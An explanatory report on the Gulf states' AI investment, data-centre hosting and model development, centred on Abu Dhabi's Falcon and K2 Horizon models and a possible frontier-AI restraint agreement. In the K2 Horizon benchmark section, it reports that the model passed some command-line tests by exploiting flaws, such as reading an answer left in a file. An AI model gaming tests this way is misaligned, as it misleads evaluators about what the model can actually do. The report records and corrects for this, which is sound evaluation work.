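# The Gulf states and frontier AI as investors, hosts and possible developers

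## What the Gulf states bring to AI and what a restraint agreement would ask of them

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia are oil-exporting monarchies on the Arabian Peninsula and the two largest economies in the six-state Gulf Cooperation Council (GCC). Both governments see artificial intelligence as a way out of dependence on oil. The UAE published a national AI strategy and appointed a minister for AI in 2017, and Saudi Arabia founded a data and AI authority in 2019. Since then, their state-backed funds and companies have bought shares in American AI companies, offered sites and electricity for American data centres, and trained their own language models.

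American companies build the frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability reached anywhere at the time. Chinese companies are some way behind. Some researchers and politicians want a restraint agreement, an international agreement under which states forgo or limit the development of frontier AI, usually in return for benefits. How much the Gulf states would give up under such an agreement depends on what they want from AI. They may give up little if rent from data centres and shares in other countries' companies are enough for them, but if they want a frontier capability of their own, the agreement would deny them that.

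### Capital, energy and land

The Gulf monarchies are among the few governments with money to spare for AI on the scale the industry now needs. They keep much of it in sovereign wealth funds, which are state-owned investment funds. *Gulf States Retain Advantages in the AI Race Despite War* (Alexander, 2026) puts the assets of all the Gulf funds at more than $5 trillion. About $313 billion of capital left the six Gulf Cooperation Council states in 2024, equal to 13% of their GDP. Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta planned to invest roughly twice that in 2026 alone. Gulf money therefore cannot fund the whole industry, but it can matter a great deal to a single company or data center campus.

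The UAE has more financial flexibility than Saudi Arabia. Its state-owned investors hold $2.9 trillion, behind only those of the United States and China, according to figures from the research firm Global SWF reported in The Star's *Sovereign funds move into tech with US$15 trillion* (2026). Before the American and Israeli war on Iran began in February 2026, the UAE was running a large budget surplus, while forecasters expected Saudi Arabia to run a deficit of about 6% of GDP.

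Electricity is cheap in both countries, largely because power stations burn domestic gas that has traditionally cost them far less than the market price. Solar and wind power are becoming even cheaper. A Saudi solar project that won its contract in October 2025 had a cost of 1.1 US cents per kilowatt-hour, the second-lowest on record. In Abu Dhabi, the energy company Masdar is building a 5.2-gigawatt (GW) solar plant with a very large battery, due in 2027. One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. The original plan was to use this power to make hydrogen for export, but most of it will now go to data centres.

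Alexander gives speed about as much weight as price. State bodies control most generation and distribution, and land is plentiful, so a large energy project can go from conception to operation within a few years. The Gulf also has none of the local campaigns that have blocked or delayed dozens of data centres in the United States, partly because data centres do not affect the subsidised household tariff and partly because political protest is rare. The climate offsets some of this advantage. Data centres in the region draw about 1.8 units of electricity for every unit that reaches the computers, against a world average of 1.54, and cooling also needs water. Saudi data centres used 15 billion litres in one year, according to *AI, the Gulf, and the US* (Soliman 2026), a primer from the Middle East Institute in Washington.

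The Gulf's existing data centre capacity is modest. Ray, Pan and Brens (2026), in *The new playbook for AI leadership*, put the UAE's at 0.414 gigawatts (GW), and at the end of 2024 most of the region's capacity served ordinary cloud computing. Far more is planned, including 5 GW at a campus in Abu Dhabi and more than 6 GW in Saudi Arabia. Both projects were going ahead in September 2026 despite the war, according to Al-Eqtisadiah's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026). The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the United States had about 15 GW of AI computing at the start of 2026, roughly three quarters of the world's total. By that estimate, the Abu Dhabi campus alone would equal a quarter of the world's AI computing at that time. Soliman reports 8 to 10 GW of planned AI computing in Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Qatar, but also an expectation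 that data centre capacity across the whole GCC will reach only 3.3 GW by 2030. Much of the planned capacity may therefore not be built until after 2030, if at all.

A large part of it would be hosted compute, meaning AI computing on a state's territory that foreign companies use and often run.

### Chips and researchers

Neither state makes the advanced chips that fill an AI data centre. The American company Nvidia, which has a near-monopoly, designs them in the United States and has them manufactured in Taiwan. The US government controls exports of these chips, and shipping them to the Gulf requires a licence, so for now the two states' access to the best hardware depends on Washington. It granted the first licences for Nvidia's Blackwell chips to Emirati and Saudi companies in November 2025. Saudi Arabia is encouraging dozens of domestic chip-design firms. Soliman thinks that the Gulf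 states could also still go through Beijing, though that route would be longer and more complicated.

The domestic research base is also thin. Ray and colleagues cite a Stanford index that ranks the UAE twenty-second of twenty-four countries for concentration of AI talent, and note that expatriates make up 89% of the population. Google paid for their study, and the UAE embassy supports other work at the centre that published it, so neither sponsor had much reason to want a harsh verdict on Emirati talent. But the UAE ranked fourteenth in the world in 2025 for papers accepted at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Both governments recruit heavily abroad, and Alexander cites an estimate that the two countries together have 1.1% of the world's AI workforce, well above their share of the world's population.

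### The companies, funds and laboratories

Abu Dhabi, the largest and richest of the UAE's seven emirates, leads the country's AI effort. Its main AI company, G42, develops models and applications and invests in data centres. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, a brother of Abu Dhabi's ruler, formed G42 in 2018. G42 is the majority shareholder of Khazna, which operates most of the UAE's data centres. Khazna (2025) announced the investment company MGX and the American firm Silver Lake as minority owners.

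Mubadala, one of Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth funds, manages $385 billion (Abu Dhabi Media Office, *Mubadala records growth in assets returns and deployments in 2025*). Mubadala and G42 are the founding partners of MGX, the emirate's specialist AI investor, whose creation the government announced in March 2024 (UAE Embassy, *Abu Dhabi Launches Comprehensive Global Investment Strategy on Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). MGX has raised $49 billion for its first fund (Nagraj, *Abu Dhabi's AI investment firm MGX raises $49bn for new fund*, 2026) and aims for a portfolio of $100 billion.

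The last two members of the Abu Dhabi group are research institutions. The Technology Innovation Institute (TII) is a government research centre, and the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI), founded in 2019, is a graduate university. Together they have produced the emirate's best-known models, including Falcon and the recent K2 Horizon.

Most of Saudi Arabia's money for AI comes from the Public Investment Fund (PIF), the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund. PIF (2026) reported assets above $900 billion, six times the figure for 2015. Semafor's *PIF's assets shrink by $10 billion* (2026) noted, however, that the total slipped during 2025, the first fall this decade. The Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority (SDAIA) leads on regulation and began developing the Arabic language model ALLaM. In May 2025 PIF launched Humain as the national AI champion. Humain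 took over ALLaM and is now building data centres.

### Training, weights and computing power

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. To train it, the developer feeds it text cut into tokens (fragments of about three quarters of an English word), has it predict each next token, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. The resulting numbers are the model's weights, and anyone who has them can run the model, with or without the developer's consent. Some developers publish the weights, which makes the model open-weight. A fully open model also comes with its code, training data and method, so that others can repeat the work.

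Engineers call the running of a trained model inference. A single answer costs very little, but the expense continues for as long as people use the model. Training is a large cost that comes first, and its size is easy to estimate. To predict a token, the model performs about two arithmetic operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out the adjustments takes about four more. Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that go into training a model, is therefore roughly:

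training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Many recent models use only some of their parameters on any one token, and for these models the formula includes only the active parameters. Training a model with 70 billion active parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³), or 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Nvidia's H100, a chip announced in 2022, can perform about 10¹⁵ such operations per second at its peak and perhaps 40% of that in a real training run. At that lower rate, the example run would take 10,000 H100s about eighteen days, and a run a hundred times larger would take 100,000 of them six months. Because data centres hold many kinds of chip, analysts count chips in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same computing power. A newer chip two and a half times as fast counts as 2.5.

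An H100 draws roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, so each gigawatt at the planned campuses could power about 700,000 of them. A single user controlling all those chips could finish the larger run in under a month. A Gulf state's ability to train a frontier model on its own soil would then depend more on who controls the chips and who knows how to use them than on the size of the data centers.

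Training compute appeals to regulators because they can estimate it in advance and check it against a count of chips. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a model poses systemic risk once its training compute passes 10²⁵ FLOP. But training methods improve, so the same amount of compute produces a more capable model each year, and a limit that stops developers from advancing the frontier today may not do so later.

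### The nonproliferation bargain

A restraint agreement asks states to forgo a capability in return for access, benefits or security. The usual precedent is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The five states that had already tested nuclear weapons kept them, while every other member gave up the right to acquire them and accepted international inspection of its nuclear material. In return, the treaty affirms a right to peaceful nuclear technology, and the five promised to negotiate towards disarmament. Security came mostly from outside the treaty, as it did for Japan, West Germany and South Korea, which went without a bomb under American protection. Most members have kept to the bargain, but India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a weapon in 2006.

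A promise to forgo a weapon leaves much of the knowledge and equipment in place. A state has latent capability when it could quickly build something forbidden or forgone but has not built it. Japan is the standard example because it has reprocessing technology and tonnes of separated plutonium. Breakout is a rapid move from latent to actual capability by leaving or breaking an agreement. Enrichment plants shorten the time needed for breakout, which is why Saudi Arabia's demand for a right to enrich uranium has troubled American negotiators.

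In AI, latent capability would consist of a large stock of chips within the state's reach, a team that had already done large training runs, and the data and code for another. A state with only the money would need years to assemble all this, while one that already had it might need months to train a frontier model. Having a frontier model's weights would shorten the time further, since the state could run the model without training anything.

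Under an AI agreement modelled on nuclear ones, states outside the frontier would keep their training below some limit and let inspectors verify how they use their chips. In return, they might receive access to the best models, a share of computing capacity or revenue, or a security guarantee. For the UAE and Saudi Arabia, the limit would apply first to their own models. If it also bound the leading countries, it would restrict what American tenants could train in Gulf data centres and might lower the value of Gulf shares in American companies. Inference could continue. Alexander expects the balance of computing to shift from training to inference in the coming years, and the Gulf's position between Europe, Asia and Africa helps with inference because shorter distances mean faster responses. A good part of the hosting business could therefore survive a cap on training.

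The nuclear comparison is weakest on benefits. A reactor supplies electricity for decades, and its foreign builder cannot easily take it back. Access to a frontier model usually runs over a network, so the supplier can end it within hours. The same model may also serve a ministry, an oil company and an intelligence service, which makes it hard to separate the civilian benefit a state receives from the strategic capability it forgoes. A government that accepts access instead of developing its own capability has to trust the supplier, and how much it asks for in return will depend on how much it trusts that supplier.

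### Two readings of Gulf ambitions

On one reading, the Gulf states want income, access to the best technology and a position that makes them hard to do without. Hosting and investing provide all three. Data centres create demand for the energy the region produces, and Alexander argues that AI suits Gulf economies unusually well because migrants, who hold most private-sector jobs, would bear much of any job loss. Abu Dhabi's willingness to give up Chinese suppliers for American chips fits this reading, since a state that puts access first will accept conditions to get it. Soliman expects a region that supplies both energy and large-scale computing to gain real bargaining power. A government with these aims could sign a restraint agreement that protected its income and access.

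On the other reading, hosting is a step towards an independent capability, or insurance in case access fails. Soliman leans towards this reading when he writes that the Gulf states want to be "developers and deployers of advanced technology" as well as investors and consumers. As evidence he points to G42, Humain's Arabic model and a new Qatari infrastructure company. These examples don't establish that the states are aiming for the frontier, because a country can develop a good Arabic model far below it, and an agreement with a high limit on training compute would not restrict such work. A government that intends to reach the frontier would have to refuse a binding limit, while one that wants insurance might accept the limit, provided it could keep its chips, its researchers and a short path to breakout.

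Spending alone cannot show which reading is right, because a data centre looks much the same under either. The first would be more likely if the states' own training runs stay far below the frontier even though they could pay for larger ones, if tenants get most of the chips, and if the funds buy shares without seeking model weights or technical knowledge in return. The second would be more likely if domestic laboratories receive a growing share of the chips and keep staff who can carry out a whole training run. Stronger evidence for the second would be governments giving up money or American goodwill for control, in the form of a second chip supplier, possession of model weights, or a legal right to do something they do not yet do.

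Official statements deserve less weight because governments trying to attract investors have reason to sound ambitious. Some of the evidence is also ambiguous. For example, a fully open model proves that a team can manage every stage of training, which is part of latent capability, but publishing it gives everyone else the method. The two governments may also want different things, because Abu Dhabi has more money per citizen and has been training models for longer.

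## The models Abu Dhabi has built, from Falcon to K2 Horizon

Abu Dhabi's two research institutions, TII and MBZUAI, each make a series of models. TII's Falcon series briefly led the rankings of open models in 2023, and the latest model in MBZUAI's K2 series, K2 Horizon, appeared in September 2026. The size of the training runs, the origin of their data and how the models compare with American and Chinese rivals are the most direct evidence of how close the emirate is to the frontier and how hard it is trying to get there.

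### Falcon and Jais

In May 2023 TII released the weights of Falcon 40B, a model with 40 billion parameters. TII had trained it on 1 trillion tokens over about two months, using 384 Nvidia A100 chips (the generation before the H100) rented from Amazon's cloud. Most of the text came from RefinedWeb, a data set TII made by filtering public web pages and removing duplicates. Other developers then relied heavily on hand-picked books and papers, but TII showed that well-cleaned web text could do about as well. Falcon 40B took first place in the best-known ranking of open models, run by the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

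Falcon 180B followed in September 2023. TII trained its 180 billion parameters on 3.5 trillion tokens, again in Amazon's cloud, with up to 4,096 A100s. Training took 6 × (1.8 × 10¹¹) × (3.5 × 10¹²), or 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The model narrowly beat Meta's Llama 2 on the Hugging Face ranking, and its scores fell between those of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The research group Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, then the world's best model, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Falcon 180B used roughly a fifth of that, and no Abu Dhabi model since has come as close to the leading model of its time.

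Falcon 180B did not keep its lead for long. It was expensive to run, and in April 2024 it was beaten by Meta's Llama 3, a 70-billion-parameter model trained on about 15 trillion tokens of text. TII turned to small models that run on a laptop or a single chip. The largest Falcon 3 model, released in December 2024, had 10 billion parameters, and the largest in the Falcon-H1 series of 2025 had 34 billion. TII also began to specialise in Arabic, first with Falcon Arabic in 2025 and most recently with Falcon Emirati, a 7-billion-parameter model released in October 2026.

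Jais was designed for Arabic from the start. MBZUAI, G42's subsidiary Inception and the American chip company Cerebras released the 13-billion-parameter model in August 2023. Good Arabic text is scarce online, so they mixed 116 billion Arabic tokens with 279 billion English ones, expecting the model to apply some of what it learned in English to Arabic. They made a later 70-billion-parameter version by adding Arabic to Llama 2.

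### From a Chinese base model to one built from scratch

In 2024, MBZUAI released its first K2 model, which had 65 billion parameters, along with the model's training data and code. The model is unrelated to Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot. MBZUAI's next K2 model, K2 Think, relied much more on other developers' work.

Developers usually make a reasoning model in two stages. Pre-training on a very large body of text produces a base model and takes most of the computing power. Post-training then teaches the base model to follow instructions and work through problems, partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task and the developer's software rewards good attempts. For K2 Think, released in September 2025, MBZUAI did only the post-training. It started from Qwen2.5-32B, a base model it got for free from the Chinese company Alibaba. Alibaba had trained that model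 on about 18 trillion tokens, which works out at 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly as much computation as Falcon 180B took.

The launch statement on PR Newswire called K2 Think fully open source, "from training data and parameter weights to software code". K2 Think is built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5, and Alibaba has not published that model's training data, so the claim about training data could apply only to what MBZUAI added.

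MBZUAI replaced the Chinese base model with its own within three months. *K2-V2* (2025), the K2 Team's report, describes a 70-billion-parameter model trained from scratch on 12.25 trillion tokens. The model is dense, meaning it uses all its parameters on every token. It outperformed Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B and approached the newer Qwen3-235B. Its pre-training took about 5.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP (6 × 7 × 10¹⁰ parameters × 1.225 × 10¹³ tokens), more than that of any other model in the Falcon, Jais or K2 series.

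In January 2026 MBZUAI (2026) announced K2 Think V2, a reasoning model built on K2-V2, and presented it as a milestone for the UAE's "technological sovereignty". The announcement described it as the first K2 Think to be open from end to end, including the pre-training data, which implies that the first version was not fully open.

### How K2 Horizon works

MBZUAI launched K2 Horizon, a set of six models with 0.9 billion to 375 billion parameters, on 3 September 2026 (MBZUAI, 2026). The smallest is meant for watches and glasses, and the largest for businesses. The models were developed by the Institute of Foundation Models (IFM), which MBZUAI founded in May 2025. IFM has offices in Abu Dhabi, Silicon Valley and Paris.

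The 375-billion-parameter flagship is a mixture-of-experts model, meaning that many of its layers contain small networks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. According to *K2-Horizon* (2026), the K2 Team's technical report, 58 of the flagship's 61 layers each have 192 experts. The router picks eight, and one further expert works on every token. The model therefore uses only about 23.6 billion parameters for each token, which reduces the computation needed, but all 375 billion must be held in memory. The weights take up 758 gigabytes and fit on a single server with eight Nvidia H200 chips.

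The team pre-trained the flagship on 15.1 trillion tokens of web pages, code, mathematics and other text. It then trained the model on another 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen material, while increasing the amount of text the model can handle at once to about 520,000 tokens. For post-training, the team made five copies of the model and used reinforcement learning to specialise each in one area, such as web search or scientific reasoning. It then merged their weights into one model and fine-tuned that on a final 0.33 trillion tokens.

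Much of the training text came from other developers' models. The team's pipelines produced about 10 trillion tokens of synthetic text for pre-training across the six models. The team used Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to generate worked solutions to about 250 million mathematics problems. GPT-OSS-120B then rewrote many of the solutions as study guides and dialogues. It also generated 259 million programming tasks and wrote plans, memoranda and lesson notes based on web documents. The team did not check most of the answers, reasoning that a solution with a wrong final answer still contains thousands of tokens of valid steps and that strict filtering would make the data less varied.

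For fine-tuning, the K2 Team used two newer Chinese models, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, to generate tasks and worked examples of an AI agent carrying them out. The team reports that switching to these stronger models improved the result. The mixture-of-experts layers also follow a DeepSeek design, and three of the smaller models copy the dimensions of Alibaba's Qwen3. MBZUAI no longer needs to start from a Chinese company's weights, but it still draws substantially on Chinese models.

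The release was also less complete at first than the launch statement suggested. MBZUAI said every model came with weights, code, training data and methodology. The model card for a compressed version of the flagship, IFM's *K2-Horizon-375B-A23B-FP8*, offered the final weights, with the data, training code and intermediate versions to follow. By November the K2 Team had published 380 intermediate versions, 21.6 terabytes of training data and the code for every stage. The team does not redistribute the multilingual text or the public data sets that it took from others, and it released tools for regenerating the later training data but not the data itself. Even so, few developers have disclosed as much about a model this large.

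### Training compute

The flagship processed 17.3 trillion tokens across all three stages. Its training compute was about 6 × (2.36 × 10¹⁰) × (1.73 × 10¹³), or 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, half that of K2-V2. The dense 32-billion-parameter model in the same release used nearly twice as much compute as the flagship, because it uses all its parameters on every token and was trained on more text. The six models together used about 9.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the EU AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ for a single model.

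OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the training compute of their best models. Epoch AI estimated that Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. The leading models of late 2026 have probably used more.

| Model | Year | Active parameters | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 40B | 2023 | 40 billion | 1 trillion | 2.4 × 10²³ |
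| Falcon 180B | 2023 | 180 billion | 3.5 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁴ |
| K2-V2 | 2025 | 70 billion | 12.25 trillion | 5.1 × 10²⁴ |
| K2 Horizon 32B | 2026 | 32 billion | 24.1 trillion | 4.7 × 10²⁴ |
| K2 Horizon 375B | 2026 | 23.6 billion | 17.3 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek-V3 (China) | 2024 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| GPT-4 (US) | 2023 | undisclosed | undisclosed | about 2 × 10²⁵ |
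| Grok 4 (US) | 2025 | undisclosed | undisclosed | about 5 × 10²⁶ |

Abu Dhabi's largest training runs have hardly grown since Falcon 180B, while the leading American runs grew about 25-fold between GPT-4 and Grok 4. K2 Horizon's flagship used about one two-hundredth of Grok 4's compute. The formula for estimating compute leaves out the attempts a model makes during reinforcement learning, preliminary experiments and the training that the team discarded. Even if these doubled the flagship's total, it would still be about one-hundredth of Grok 4's.

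Training compute is an imperfect guide to capability. K2 Horizon is far better than Falcon 180B despite using less compute, and DeepSeek-V3 came close to the best American models of late 2024 with only 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A developer can therefore get near the frontier with a small training run, but this takes unusually good methods, and rivals with good methods and more chips will usually stay ahead.

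A lack of money does not explain the small scale of these training runs. At the rate of 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second used earlier for an H100, 10,000 chips could train all six K2 Horizon models in less than a month. Renting the chips at $2 to $3 an hour each would cost $13 million to $20 million, not counting salaries, experiments and failed runs. On the same assumptions, a run the size of Grok 4's would cost roughly $700 million to $1 billion. MGX's first fund alone could pay for dozens of runs that size.

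Access to chips may have been a tighter limit, since the K2 Team trained on H200s, which are older than the Blackwell chips Washington now licenses. But the team also shared its cluster with other users, and a government in a hurry to reach the frontier would probably have given its best laboratory priority for chips.

### K2 Horizon's standing among other models

At launch, K2 Horizon's flagship scored 47 on the Intelligence Index, an average of test results compiled by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. That was 30 points more than its predecessor. Later figures are much lower. The model catalogue LLMBase lists 37.8, and Artificial Analysis' own Spanish-language page, *Análisis de inteligencia, rendimiento y precio de K2 Horizon 375B A23B*, lists 31.

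The index has changed since K2 Horizon's launch, but the model has not got worse. The score of 47 comes from version 4.1.1, which Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced on 6 August. On 4 September, the day after the launch, Artificial Analysis (2026) moved to version 4.2. The new version dropped GPQA Diamond, a science test that the best models had nearly mastered and on which K2 Horizon scored 87%, and added two harder tests of office work and long documents. It also doubled the weight of tests whose questions or answers developers cannot see, to 40%. The 37.8 probably comes from this version. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* now describes a later version, 5.0.1, with nine tests, which probably accounts for the 31. Scores from different versions can reflect changes in the tests as well as in the models, as Raschka points out in *AA Intelligence Index*, so only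 scores from the same version can be compared fairly.

Some scores from August 2026 can be compared with the flagship's 47. Willison (2026), a programmer who follows new models closely, noted that two large Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored 53, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scored 52. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B also scored 52, five points more than the flagship, though its 27 billion parameters are fewer than a tenth of the flagship's total.

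Better models than these were available. When version 4.2 came out, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 ranked first and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra second. Among laboratories, Meta and Musk's SpaceXAI came next, followed by Moonshot, the highest-placed Chinese company, and then Z.AI, which makes GLM-5.2. K2 Horizon was six points behind GLM-5.2 on the earlier version, so it was even further behind the best American and Chinese models.

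It does better against other open models, scoring 31 on the current index, compared with a median of 18 for large open-weight models. In mid-October Artificial Analysis named Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL the best American open-weight model, with 26 points. If both scores come from the same version of the index, MBZUAI's model scored higher than any American company's open-weight model at that time.

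Individual tests, all from the K2 Team's report, show where the flagship is strong:

| Test | K2 Horizon 375B | GLM-5.2 | Qwen 3.8 27B | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toolathlon-Verified (using software tools) | 65.3 | 59.9 | not given | 71.6 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (working at a command line) | 70.2 | 77.9 | 79.8 | 80.5 |
| τ³-Banking (customer service) | 34.0 | 34.6 | 48.0 | 37.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 32.0 | 41.1 | 33.9 | 41.3 |
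| CritPt (research physics) | 8.6 | 20.9 | 5.4 | 16.9 |

The flagship comes closest to the leading models on tool use and long office tasks, which its developers concentrated on in post-training. It is furthest behind on research physics and expert questions, which the K2 Team calls its main gap. This gap matters for judging a frontier programme because AI would need hard scientific reasoning to speed up research.

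The team's choice of rivals somewhat flatters its flagship. The main comparison includes GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, but not GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Fable 5. It also leaves out Kimi K3, one of the flagship's teacher models, and Qwen 3.8 27B, which appears only beside the team's own 32-billion-parameter model. The team includes Fable 5 in a separate analysis of the command-line test, where it passed 80% of the time in fewer than half as many steps as K2 Horizon.

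The same report includes a check for cheating on that test. The team had another model review the flagship's 500 successful attempts, and the reviewer judged that 24 had exploited flaws in the test, for example by reading an answer left in a file. Counting these as failures lowers the score from 70.2% to 66.9%.

### What the models are for

Jais and the latest Falcon models exist mainly to serve Arabic. Arabic text is scarce, the dialects differ widely, and foreign companies have less reason than an Arab government to serve them well. Saudi Arabia's ALLaM has a similar purpose. This purpose explains K2 Horizon less well. Multilingual text makes up only about 7% of its pre-training data, spread over 17 languages, and the team had prepared more French than Arabic. The team did take particular care to tokenize Arabic efficiently, and it reused the Arabic collection assembled for Jais. But the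 published comparisons cover agents, coding, science and general knowledge, and none specifically tests Arabic.

Official announcements stress domestic control as the reason for building these models. A ministry that runs a model on its own server does not have to send its data abroad, and no foreign supplier can switch the model off. But any state can get the same benefits by downloading GLM-5.2 or Qwen 3.8, which scored higher. By training its own model, Abu Dhabi also knows what went into the data, can change any stage of the process, and does not have to explain to Washington why its government runs on Chinese software. Its control is still partial, because the chips are American and much of the training text came from American and Chinese models.

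The K2 Team itself talks most about open science. Eric Xing, the founder of IFM, told Reuters' *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code* (2026) that the release should show policymakers that "openness and competitive performance are not mutually exclusive". Outside researchers benefit because they can trace a model's abilities back to its data, which they cannot do with GLM-5.2 or Claude. Abu Dhabi gets attention and a better chance of attracting scientists. It also gives up little by publishing its methods, because it is behind its competitors and has no lead to protect.

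Building these models also gives a team practice in handling training failures. At one point in the pre-training of K2 Horizon's flagship model, the prediction error jumped from about 0.9 to 18. When the team restarted from a recent saved copy, the error usually jumped again at almost the same place. The run got past that point only when the team went back to a much earlier copy, and then new trouble appeared a little further on. The team went back to an earlier copy 40 times during pre-training. Engineers learn to handle such failures through experience, so a team that has dealt with them could manage a larger run sooner than one that has only rented other companies' models.

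Having its own models and developers gives Abu Dhabi some insurance. If the United States cut off access to its best models, the emirate could keep running K2 Horizon, which is about as good as the smaller American models of mid-2026 on several office tasks. Downloaded Chinese models would offer a similar fallback at first, but the domestic team would matter more a year later, when somebody had to improve K2 Horizon without help from abroad. That would require the team to stay and the chips to keep running, and MBZUAI can't guarantee either.

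### A frontier programme or a capable follower

There is a serious case that Abu Dhabi is working towards the frontier. Within a year MBZUAI went from post-training a Chinese model to training a large mixture-of-experts model from scratch, using its own software and some new architectural ideas it developed. One of these ideas applies the mixture-of-experts design to another part of the network. It let a model with about 4.7 billion active parameters nearly match a dense model seven times as large.

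The team has also practised the kind of prediction that larger runs depend on. Before choosing its mix of training text, it trained 33 small models on each of three candidate mixes and used them to forecast the scores of much larger models. A mix heavy in instructions and worked answers did best in the small models, but one heavy in web text was forecast to do best at larger scale, and the team chose that one. It never trained a large model on the rejected mix, so nobody knows whether the forecast was right. Still, the work suggests that the team wanted more than a respectable open model, which it could have built by copying someone else's recipe.

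MBZUAI also describes K2 Horizon as evidence of the UAE's leadership in "frontier-grade" AI, and Xing praises "a country that decided to build AI rather than wait for it".

The evidence that Abu Dhabi is a follower is stronger. Its training compute has stayed at about its 2023 level, although the emirate could afford far more. Its flagship model performs worse than a Chinese model with a small fraction as many parameters. Above all, it uses other companies' models as teachers for its own. The K2 Team has found ways to get more out of these teachers. For example, on tasks that a teacher had failed, the team had an adviser model that could see the solution give hints, which raised the share of tasks with at least one successful example from 54% to 73%. Such techniques can make a student model somewhat better than its teacher on particular tasks, but they work best while someone else keeps releasing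 better teachers, and Chinese companies may not always do so.

Abu Dhabi is therefore best described as a capable follower with some of what it would need to build frontier models. It has a team that can carry out a training run from start to finish, and the data and code for another. To match Grok 4's training compute, it would need 100,000 H100s for about five months, a small part of what the emirate's planned campus could hold. It would also have to produce much more of its own training data, because a frontier model has no stronger model to learn from. Frontier laboratories get past this partly through reinforcement learning on very hard problems, a stage that took less than five days for K2 Horizon's flagship model.

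## Who does the research and the Gulf's dependence on foreign scientists

About 1.2 million of the UAE's 11 million residents are citizens, or roughly 11%. Saudi Arabia had 19.6 million citizens in 2024, or 56% of its residents. Both states still hire many of their senior AI scientists from abroad. A frontier programme in either country would depend heavily on them, and they could leave by choice or because their home governments told them to.

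### Research staff in Abu Dhabi and Saudi Arabia

MBZUAI started with seven professors. By August 2026 it had 140 (MBZUAI, 2026), and Aletihad reported earlier that it had recruited more than 50 of them from leading institutions around the world. *President's message* (Xing) lists another 254 researchers and postdoctoral fellows, and long-term targets of 400 professors and 1,500 researchers. Most of its professors and researchers do not train language models, since the university also works on robotics, biology and computer vision.

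The group behind a single model is much smaller. The *K2-V2* report credits 38 people, including several from the American chip company Cerebras. Eight of them handled training and infrastructure. Six of the 38 worked on at least three of the five technical jobs, which were preparing data for the main stage of training, preparing data for later stages, running the training, fine-tuning and evaluation. TII's main paper on the Falcon models has 14 authors.

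Author lists are a rough measure because laboratories differ in whom they credit, but the gap with the American companies is large. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 names more than 250 people, and Google's report on Gemini 2.5 names more than 3,000. In August 2025 OpenAI had about 3,000 employees and paid special bonuses to roughly 1,000 of them, mostly researchers and engineers. China's DeepSeek, which credits about 150 people with the research and engineering for DeepSeek-V3, is closer in size to the Abu Dhabi teams.

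The K2 Team does not publish its members' nationalities or say where each of them works. The Institute of Foundation Models has its headquarters in Abu Dhabi, but MBZUAI held the launch in California, where it opened a laboratory in Sunnyvale (MBZUAI, 2025). An office there can hire people who would not move to the Gulf, but it is subject to American law, and Abu Dhabi could not count on its staff in a dispute with Washington. K2 Horizon is weaker evidence of what the emirate could do alone if much of the work was done in Sunnyvale.

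Saudi Arabia's strongest research institution is the King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST), which opened on the Red Sea coast in 2009. It too hires well-known foreigners, such as Jürgen Schmidhuber, a German pioneer of neural networks who became head of its AI initiative in 2021. Humain's research staff is harder to measure, because much of the company builds and runs data centres. Saudi Arabia has about sixteen times as many citizens as the UAE, so it could eventually staff a laboratory with its own people far more easily.

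### What the Gulf offers researchers

Ray and colleagues judge that Emirati salaries compete with Silicon Valley's, and neither state taxes personal income. The judgement about salaries is probably right for ordinary research posts, but less likely to be right for the few people who have led frontier training runs, some of whom Meta offered more than $100 million each in 2025.

Professors at MBZUAI also do not have to chase research grants, according to Digital Watch's *UAE university bets on AI to secure global talent*. They can work on large training runs, which few universities elsewhere can afford. KAUST has a supercomputer with 2,800 Nvidia chips from the H100 generation.

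MBZUAI gives all its students full scholarships, and KAUST does the same for its graduate students. MBZUAI received more than 8,000 applications for autumn 2025 and accepted 5% (Gulf News, *Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence welcomes largest cohort*). TII has no students, so it works through universities. In February 2026, it agreed to sponsor research and fellowships at New York University's Abu Dhabi campus (TII, 2026).

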